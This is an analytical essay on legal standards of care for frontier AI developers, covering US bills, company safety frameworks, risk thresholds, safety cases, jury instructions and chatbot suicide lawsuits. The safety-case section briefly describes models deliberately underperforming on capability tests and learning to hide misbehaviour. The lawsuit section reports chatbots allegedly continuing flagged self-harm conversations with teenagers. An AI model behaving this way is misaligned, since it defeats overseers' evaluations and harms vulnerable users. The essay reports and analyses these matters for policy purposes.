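According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is emerging that frontier developers should implement and publish safety frameworks. There is less agreement about how safe a framework must make a model. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July 2026, tries to define this. It calls for "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which it defines as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and magnitude of each.

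The FRONTIER test is an expected-value test, but it is less strict than the marginal Hand formula because it compares the whole model's benefits with the remaining risk, rather than the cost of each further safeguard with the harm it would prevent. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with no safety program leaves an expected loss of $4 billion. If the model's benefits were worth $10 billion, the model would pass the FRONTIER test without a safety program, even though the basic program would prevent $2 billion of expected loss for $10 million.

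The definition therefore requires less mitigation when a model is more useful. Even an ordinary marginal test would fix this flaw in the bill, as would adding the second requirement from *Beshada*, which is to reduce any remaining risk as far as the product's use allows.

For the largest developers, licensed private verifiers would decide whether mitigation was acceptable. The bill defines this group by revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, which *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates would cover about five companies. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, favors this arrangement because verifiers, unlike technical rules written into a statute, can adapt as technology changes. A verifier would have a reason to be careful, since it could lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, but it would still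 be applying a lenient definition.

The July bill also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Disobeying the suspension could bring fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, gives a maximum of $1 million per violation per day for breaches of the bill's transparency rules. Breaking one of those rules for a year could therefore cost up to $365 million, which a company with billions in revenue might choose to pay if compliance would cost more.

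Trahan outlined a revised bill on November 19. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the July version would have overridden state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, but the revision would let more protective state laws stand. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards.

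### Proposals that leave the level to an agency

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed too dangerous.

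The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as a minimum standard that states could exceed. If a bill like this tells an agency to write safety standards, it may also leave the agency to choose between balancing costs against benefits and giving priority to preventing severe, irreversible harm. Courts would then have to decide whether the agency may, or must, consider cost, as they did with the Clean Air Act. Congress could avoid years of litigation by answering that question in the statute.

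The SAFE AI Act would also allow regulators to limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. This would impose a specific precaution without first setting an acceptable level of risk. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports a similar idea in Amodei's November outline, a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a powerful new model to build more advanced successors.

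A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further and permanently ban superintelligent AI. A permanent ban would allow no exceptions, whatever the cost to developers or the benefits to patients.

| Text | Level of precaution | Who judges it | How the developer shows compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Reasonable care | Developer, then courts | Written safety protocol |
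| SB 53 | Set by the developer | Developer, then attorney general | Published framework and reports |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Set by the developer | Developer, then state officials | Published framework and reports |
| EU Code | Risk the developer can justify as acceptable | Developer, then AI Office | Framework and report on each model |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Licensed verifiers, for the largest developers | Audits and assessments |
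| MONITOR Act | Enough to win approval | Regulator, relying on verifiers | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Set by the government | Government evaluators | Tests before internal or external use |

### What the companies promise

SB 53 makes a developer's own framework binding, so the framework's wording has legal consequences. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) comes closest to an absolute limit. If a model reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability, OpenAI may deploy it only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The word "minimize" suggests taking every feasible precaution, but the company can decide how much is sufficient.

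The same framework lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Google DeepMind leans more toward balancing. When it introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024, it said its plans for reducing risk should take into account the overall balance of benefits and risks. Under that approach, a large enough benefit could excuse the company from adopting a costly safeguard. The 2025 version requires a review before external release to show that the company has reduced the risk to a manageable level, but the word "manageable" doesn't specify how much cost is too much.

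Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has moved from an absolute limit toward a relative one. Early versions committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and dropped the unconditional promise to pause. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful might set the pace. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would still stop if it concluded that it could not build AI safely, but this limit depends on the company's own judgment.

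There is a sound argument for considering what rivals have released. If criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, withholding a model deprives honest users of it and protects almost nobody. But each release can then be used to justify the next. If ten developers in turn release models that each raise the existing risk by 10 percent, the final risk is about 2.6 times the original. A regulator can prevent this by measuring every model against one fixed baseline.

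SB 53 partly fixes this problem by exempting information only if it is publicly available in similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't excuse its model's output by pointing to a rival's chatbot. The July FRONTIER text copies this exemption, but its clause on weapons covers only assistance "that is not publicly available", so a developer could argue that a rival's release had made the assistance public. Lawmakers who want to block that argument should add the same limit on sources to the weapons clause.

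### The decision to hold back Mythos

The most costly known precaution by a frontier developer was against hacking. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, it withheld the model from general release and gave access to selected organizations so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) credits the announcement with a remarkable shift in the AI policy debate, most visibly among Trump administration officials who had dismissed such risks.

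Anthropic lost part of its lead over rivals through the delay, though HSE's approach would count in full only income that was permanently lost. Neither the true cost nor the harm avoided is public, but invented figures show what each standard would have required. Suppose withholding the model cost $2 billion, and the danger was a cyberattack on hospitals and power stations that would kill about 14,000 people, a loss valued at $200 billion.

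| Standard | Anthropic had to withhold Mythos if this lowered the chance of the attack by at least |
|---|---|
| Dollar balancing | 1 percentage point |
| Disproportion factor of 3 | 0.33 points |
| Disproportion factor of 10 | 0.1 points |
| Feasible precaution | Any amount, if the risk was significant |

Under the feasible standard, the $2 billion would not have been an excuse, because the delay did not cripple the company, which went public that November. SB 53 was already in force, but it did not itself require Anthropic to withhold Mythos, and its definition of catastrophic risk may not cover a model that helps human hackers. Another company could have released the model to everyone under the same law.

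### Putting a number on acceptable risk

Words such as "acceptable" are easier to check with a number attached. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, distinguish two kinds of limit. A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. A risk threshold is defined by how much risk is too much. For example, it might prohibit a model from raising the yearly chance of a certain amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

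They find risk thresholds more principled but harder to apply, because nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. They therefore recommend that companies first set a risk threshold, use it to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding about a model. They think regulators should ultimately set the risk thresholds. A year later, the EU Code similarly called for risk tiers defined by capabilities.

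HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident that kills 50 or more people can illustrate the method. Suppose that 100 people a year would try to make a weapon capable of killing that many, and that an unprotected model would raise each person's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. The model would add a yearly risk of:

100 × (0.0001 − 0.00001) = 0.009

| Share of attempts that safeguards stop | Added risk of a mass killing each year | Within the limit? |
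|---|---|---|
| None | About 1 in 110 | No |
| 95% | About 1 in 2,200 | No |
| 99% | About 1 in 11,000 | Yes |

The developer's target is now to stop at least 98 percent of such attempts, which its engineers can test. But testing the model can't show how many people want to kill, only how much help it gives them. If 500 people tried instead of 100, even the 99 percent safeguard would leave a risk of about 1 in 2,200.

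A developer cannot verify such a small number from experience either. To show with 95 percent confidence that a yearly risk is below 1 in 5,000, it would need about 15,000 years of operation without a disaster. Any claim to have met the threshold therefore rests on a chain of estimates, which the developer usually supplies.

A threshold can also permit too much risk. Five developers that each just met HSE's limit would together create a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000, so a regulator should set a limit for the whole industry and then divide it among developers. If the threshold is the only rule, a developer just below it can refuse a safeguard that costs almost nothing, so an AI regulator should also copy HSE's continuing duty to reduce risk below the limit.

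### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators have long required safety cases for hazardous activities such as running offshore oil platforms. A safety case lets a developer combine tests, expert judgment and monitoring plans when no single measurement is enough, and it makes the developer responsible for persuading the reviewer.

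Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four arguments that an AI developer could make:

- The model is not capable of causing the catastrophe.
- The model is capable of it, but outside controls would stop it.
- The model could get past the controls, but it is trustworthy enough not to cause harm.
- Credible AI advisers judge the model to be safe.

The arguments tend to get harder to prove as models improve. Tests can support the first argument for a weak model, but a more capable model might deliberately perform badly on them. *Congress moves at tech pace* raises a problem with incident reports that also applies to the third argument. Developers can train only against misbehavior they detect, so training may produce models that hide misbehavior better, and fewer reported incidents would not prove that a model had become safer.

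People who write a safety case may also begin with the conclusion they want. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people responsible for the safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and that they had missed the dangers the safety case was meant to find. An AI developer under pressure to release a model could make the same mistake, so someone outside the company should have the time, access and authority to reject its safety case.

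A reviewer also needs a definition of "safe enough" from outside the safety case. To apply it, the reviewer has to know which precautions the developer rejected, what each would have cost and how much harm each would have prevented. Otherwise the chatbot's developer could truthfully report that its existing measures had cut deaths from 40 a year to 30, without disclosing that it could have prevented six more deaths for 40 cents per user.

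## Judging in court whether a developer took enough care

Regulators and auditors examine a developer's precautions before anyone is hurt. After a death, a jury may have to decide, without a disproportion factor or risk threshold, whether the developer took enough care.

### What judges tell jurors

California judges instruct juries with standard texts from the state's Judicial Council. Under the general instruction on negligence, *CACI No. 401. Basic Standard of Care* (2024), a person is negligent if they do something "that a reasonably careful person would not do in the same situation", or fail to do something such a person would do. The instruction contains no formula and no dollar value for a life, so jurors who follow it could disagree about the chatbot example. One could conclude that a reasonably careful company would not spend $20 million per life saved, while another could conclude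 that such a company would not let six people a year die to save each user 40 cents.

The instruction for carelessly designed products, *CACI No. 1221. Negligence* (2024), comes closer to the Hand formula. Jurors balance what the company knew or should have known about the likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of safety measures. But the judge neither asks them to convert severity into dollars nor explains how heavy a burden must be to excuse the company. They can therefore give death extra weight without disobeying the judge.

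Some California jury instructions explicitly require extra care. *CACI No. 416. Amount of Caution Required in Transmitting Electric Power* (2023) requires companies to be "very careful" with power lines wherever harm is reasonably probable. *CACI No. 412. Duty of Care Owed Children* (2025) requires adults to be more careful with children than with other adults. Families of teenagers who died after using chatbots could try to rely on that rule, although its wording covers adults rather than companies.

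If a court treats a chatbot as a product, a family can also argue that its design was defective, without proving that anyone was careless. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court held that a design is defective if the product is less safe than ordinary consumers expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits.

When jurors compare risks and benefits, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits are greater. Jurors consider the severity and likelihood of the harm, and the feasibility, cost and disadvantages of a safer design, according to the instruction reproduced in Plaintiff Magazine's *Products-liability jury instructions*. Doubtful evidence therefore counts against the manufacturer, as it did against the mine owner in *Edwards*. Under the consumer-expectation test, a developer could not use its cost-benefit calculation as a defense at all, because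 the manufacturer "may not defend by presenting expert evidence of a risk/benefit analysis", according to a court decision quoted in *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability*.

### The Pinto verdict and its legend

In May 1972, a six-month-old Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and caught fire when another car hit it from behind. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns a few days later, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe, permanent injuries.

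In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co*, Justice Tamura (1981) wrote that the fuel tank leaked at 21 miles an hour in Ford's own crash tests. Individual improvements would have cost between $1.80 and $9.95 per car. A $15.30 package would have made the tank safe at 34 to 38 miles an hour in a collision with a car like the one that hit Gray, which was traveling at 28 to 37. A former Ford executive testified that senior managers knew about the danger and the cheap remedies but went ahead to save money. This account is the strongest version of the case against Ford, because the appeals court read the evidence in the light most favorable to the winning side.

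The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, which courts add to punish a defendant. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and the appeals court upheld it. That left Grimshaw, the boy who survived, with almost eleven times as much as the family of Gray, who died. They received $559,680, and a statute barred them from seeking punitive damages, as EBSCO notes.

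Many accounts of the Pinto case center on a memo in which Ford concluded that an $11 device to prevent fuel tank fires was not worth its cost. A teaching text from AGSM, an Australian business school, repeats the common story that Ford left the Pinto unchanged because of the memo. According to Overlawyered, a blog critical of American litigation, the law professor Gary Schwartz showed in a 1991 article, *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*, that the memo was about American cars in general rather than the Pinto. The memo's figures support this, since they cover 11 million cars and 1.5 million light trucks.

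Even with this correction, there is still evidence that Ford traded safety for money. In April 1971, managers discussed a separate report on how much the company could save by postponing even minimal improvements to its fuel systems. But the correction changes the lesson of the case, because the jury had evidence that Ford knew of a specific danger and left out cheap fixes, which is worse than having done a cost-benefit analysis.

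The verdict also doesn't show that the jurors weighed costs against benefits in dollars. The $15.30 package would have been worth its cost only if it saved at least one life for about every 13,000 cars, using the memo's $200,000 per death and leaving out injuries. Jurors who thought Ford should have installed the package either valued a life at much more than $200,000 or did not calculate at all.

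In experiments the economist W. Kip Viscusi published in 2000, mock jurors tended to punish a company more heavily if it had analyzed costs and benefits before leaving a danger in place. Using a higher value per life in the analysis did not protect the company. This is a problem for a developer that follows the advice to use official values and state its reasoning openly. The results are weaker evidence about what companies owe, because people may object to any price on a life, or only to a company setting the price while it keeps the savings.

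### The chatbot cases

No jury verdict has yet settled how much care a chatbot developer owes, though *Garcia v. Character Technologies* came closest. A mother sued in 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot modeled on a television character. Character Technologies denied the allegations, according to PolitiFact's *Chatbots’ ‘friend’-like qualities draw scrutiny*. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida held that the chatbot was a product and refused to dismiss the case, but the ruling established only that the mother's claims could go forward. Character and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the case and four related ones.

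In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued in August 2025, four months after he died by suicide. They allege that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved up the release of the model GPT-4o to beat Google by a day. By Ramakrishnan's account of the complaint, this cut months of planned safety evaluation to one week, and Altman overruled staff who wanted more time to look for dangers.

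The complaint also concerns what OpenAI did after release. The public defender Eliza Orlins writes in *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times* that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of Raine's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, but that the conversations continued.

OpenAI answered that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. It also blamed Raine's misuse of the chatbot, since its terms forbid users to seek advice on self-harm, and said he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the family's lawyer replied that Raine had used ChatGPT in the very way OpenAI had programmed it to act. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. Jurors could treat these referrals as a real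 precaution, or as a sign that the company should have tried something else much earlier.

On October 16, 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents people harmed by technology, announced three more suits against OpenAI. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died in April. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works brought the other two. They say that months of conversations with ChatGPT made them psychotic and that they are now recovering. The plaintiffs' lawyers expect all three suits to join a group of coordinated cases in San Francisco.

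Mathias Habib's parents allege that 23 days before he died, he asked ChatGPT about ending his life, and that OpenAI alerted neither them nor the authorities. They want the company to keep children off ChatGPT until an independent party verifies that it is safe, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026).

Between them, the Raine and Habib families say OpenAI should have:

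- tested the model for longer before releasing it;
- stopped conversations that its monitoring had flagged;
- warned a parent or the authorities when a child asked about suicide;
- kept children away from the chatbot until outsiders had checked it.

Stopping a flagged conversation costs little because the monitoring already exists. The main drawback is false alarms, which cut off people who are in no danger and may leave someone without help. How common they are depends on the confidence score at which the company acts. If OpenAI's scores were accurate, at most about one in ten of the messages scored above 90 percent was a false alarm, and dollar balancing and every stricter standard would favor stepping in. At a score of 20 percent, most alarms would be false, and jurors could reasonably disagree about whether to step in. Alerting parents needs more care, since a few children would be in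 danger from the parent who received the alert.

Keeping all children off the chatbot would impose a larger burden, because many use it for schoolwork. Someone who gives safety priority could still ask whether any child would lose something comparable to a life, especially if the ban lasted only until an independent check was complete.

### Proving that the missing precaution mattered

A family that proves carelessness must also prove that the carelessness caused the death. If the developer skipped a test, the family has to show that the test would have led the developer to change, delay or withdraw the model. Weil argues that this may be difficult, because nobody can trace how a model produced a harmful answer.

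In the invented chatbot example, the safeguard would prevent six of 30 deaths, so the chance that it would have saved any particular victim is 20 percent. If courts required each family to show that the safeguard would probably have saved their relative, all 30 families would lose, and the developer could leave out the safeguard without paying anyone.

Ramakrishnan answers that courts have often relaxed the rule when it would leave a whole class of deserving victims without compensation. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, jurors may infer that the negligence caused it. Under this approach all 30 families could win, including the 24 whose relatives the safeguard would not have saved.

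The table compares these approaches with strict liability, assuming that jurors think reasonable care requires only the safeguard and that damages are $14 million per death.

| Rule | Developer's yearly cost without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, with strict proof of causation | $0 | $120 million | Leave it out |
| Negligence, if jurors may infer causation | $420 million | $120 million | Install it |
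| Strict liability | $420 million | $456 million | Leave it out |

Strict liability produces less safety here than negligence, although it sounds like the toughest rule. Under strict liability the developer pays for every death whatever it does, so if it seeks profit it goes back to balancing dollars and buys only the precautions that cost less than the damages they save. A jury applying negligence law can demand more, because the developer pays for all 30 deaths if it falls short of the required care and for none if it complies.

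That advantage disappears if damages are too low. At the $2 million per death assumed earlier, leaving the safeguard out would be cheaper under all three rules.

### Strict liability against negligence

Weil's case for strict liability starts from harms that no known precaution would have prevented, since a model may behave dangerously in ways that current science can neither predict nor stop. Weil contends that a negligence suit over such a harm would fail, because the plaintiff must identify a precaution the developer failed to take, and courts do not ask whether the developer should have engaged in the activity at all. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the harm anyway, which would give it a reason to release fewer risky models or delay releasing them.

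Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite such a risk can itself be negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no AI developer that had argued in its defense that nobody could have prevented its model's behavior. Each developer instead said it had taken reasonable precautions.

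This reply is strong for a model that nobody should have released. It is less convincing for one that helps most of its users and kills a few, because *Lance* concerned drugs too harmful for anyone to use. To find the release of such a mostly helpful model negligent, a jury would have to compare all of its benefits with all of its harms, and judges sometimes keep such broad questions from juries.

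In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from AI, published a model bill for state legislatures, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which includes at least 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion of property damage, or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. Businesses that only use the model would be exempt, and victims could still sue for negligence.

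Unlike California's SB 53, the bill adds up deaths over twelve months and across all of a developer's models. It still wouldn't cover the hypothetical chatbot, with 30 deaths a year. If the same product spread to a billion users with the same share in crisis, it would contribute to 100 deaths a year and the bill would apply. A single family like the Raines could benefit from the bill only if enough other people had also died.

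Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability discourages features that benefit outsiders, and proposes a compromise within negligence law for clear failures. Under this proposal, if a model encourages a user to commit suicide or confirms a psychotic user's delusions, that behavior alone would be enough for a jury to find the developer negligent. A tougher version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful.

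The compromise would help families who cannot easily find expert witnesses, since many specialists have worked for the large developers or depend on them for access to models. Developers would still have a reason to take care, because careful ones could still win. People like Hill and Works might need a further change, since negligence law gives only limited protection against purely emotional harm.

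### When the harm is larger than the company

Any rule enforced through damages deters less once the harm exceeds what the developer owns. Suppose the developer in Ramakrishnan's example of three safety programs has $5 billion in assets. A $200 billion disaster would bankrupt it, but it cannot lose more than $5 billion. Under strict liability, removing one percentage point of risk therefore reduces the developer's expected loss by $50 million, while reducing society's total expected loss by $2 billion.

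| Next step | Added cost | Developer's own expected saving | Does it pay for the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | $50 million | Yes |
| Advanced | $40 million | $25 million | No |
| Comprehensive | $150 million | $20 million | No |

The developer would stop at the basic program and leave a 1 percent chance of the disaster, even though, for society, both of the other steps are easily worth their cost.

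Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives such a company better incentives, because each precaution improves its chance of owing nothing. The company's lawyers can also tell managers that good testing may save the firm from ruin. The figures support this argument for the advanced program. If a jury would accept that program as reasonable care, the developer could spend $50 million and face no liability, whereas the basic program would cost it $60 million, made up of $10 million for the program and an expected $50 million in damages.

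But the argument fails for the comprehensive program. A developer that took no precautions would expect to lose only $100 million, or 2 percent of its assets, so the threat of damages cannot make it spend $200 million on the program. Even if a jury were certain to demand the comprehensive program, the developer would need more than $30 billion in assets for the program to be its cheapest choice. Under strict liability it would need more than $37.5 billion, so negligence does reduce the insolvency problem, but much less than one might hope.

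The model bill does not require developers to carry insurance. It would work best for disasters that are large enough to qualify but that the developer could still pay for. A hundred deaths at $14 million each come to $1.4 billion, which a company with $5 billion could cover. For a $200 billion disaster, strict liability would leave most victims with nothing.

Weil has suggested using punitive damages to address such risks earlier. If a small accident showed that a developer had been risking a disaster it could never pay for, a court would charge it for that risk while it still had money. With the basic program in place, the expected loss to other people is 1 percent of $195 billion, or $1.95 billion, which the developer could pay. But the jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that had not happened. Courts would also have to change the law, since they now reserve punitive damages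 for outrageous conduct, such as reckless indifference to other people's rights.

Ramakrishnan also warns that after a large accident, a developer that expects a ruinous judgment has little left to lose, so it may gamble on an even riskier model that could earn enough to save the company.

### The incentive not to look

To prove reckless indifference, a victim usually has to show what the company knew. Grimshaw could show this because Ford had crash-tested its own cars and engineers had sent the results to their superiors. An AI developer that tests for dangers likewise creates documents that a victim's lawyer can later show to a jury. Regulators push car and chemical makers to test and disclose despite this risk, but AI developers face weaker rules.

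California's product instruction removes part of this incentive, because jurors consider what the company should have known as well as what it did know. But a court quoted in the council's notes to the instruction explains that a failure to test cannot cause an injury by itself; only a bad design, a manufacturing fault or a missing warning can. The Raines may therefore need to show that OpenAI rushed its testing into a week and that it would have changed something if it had spent the lost months testing.

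A developer that suspects a danger can test for it and fix it, test for it and leave it in place, or avoid finding out. Punitive damages make it more expensive to know about a danger and ignore it. In Grimshaw's case, they raised the total award from $2.5 million to $6 million. They give a company good reason to fix dangers it has already found, but also a reason not to look if it expects the repair to be costly. They can also discourage written analysis, since a manager who has heard of the Pinto memo may make the decision by phone to avoid leaving a record.

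Strict liability would not solve this. Victims would no longer have to prove carelessness, but evidence of it would still increase punitive damages. Developers would also have a stronger reason to avoid producing evidence that their models caused harm. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a company choosing between publishing a model's weights and keeping the model on its own servers. If criminals use the published copy in a cyberattack, no server logs show which model they used, so harm from the riskier kind of release is also harder to trace. Under negligence law, the company at least has to worry that a jury will consider the choice to publish careless.

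Lawsuits do encourage some caution. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that damage to a company's reputation deters it more than the money it loses in court, and suits such as *Raine* make allegations about internal decisions public. Nobody can count the tests that companies didn't run, so it is unknown whether this pressure outweighs the incentive to stay ignorant.

Legislatures could increase the liability of developers that don't investigate their risks. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages when a developer injures someone and had not tried to discover such harms, had not disclosed them, or had not hired independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors and officers could be personally liable if the company had not hired such evaluators or had omitted a precaution that a comparable developer used. Ramakrishnan doubts these changes would be enough and concludes that the law must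 require developers to investigate their risks before anyone is hurt, with outsiders checking the work.

Such a law could also require each developer to record the precautions it rejected, with their costs and the deaths they would have prevented. It could protect honest record-keeping by forbidding juries to award punitive damages merely because the record exists. Jurors could still punish the decision to reject a precaution. The developer of the invented chatbot would have to show them that it rejected a safeguard that would have cost $20 million per life saved, and they could decide that a reasonably careful company would have paid for it.
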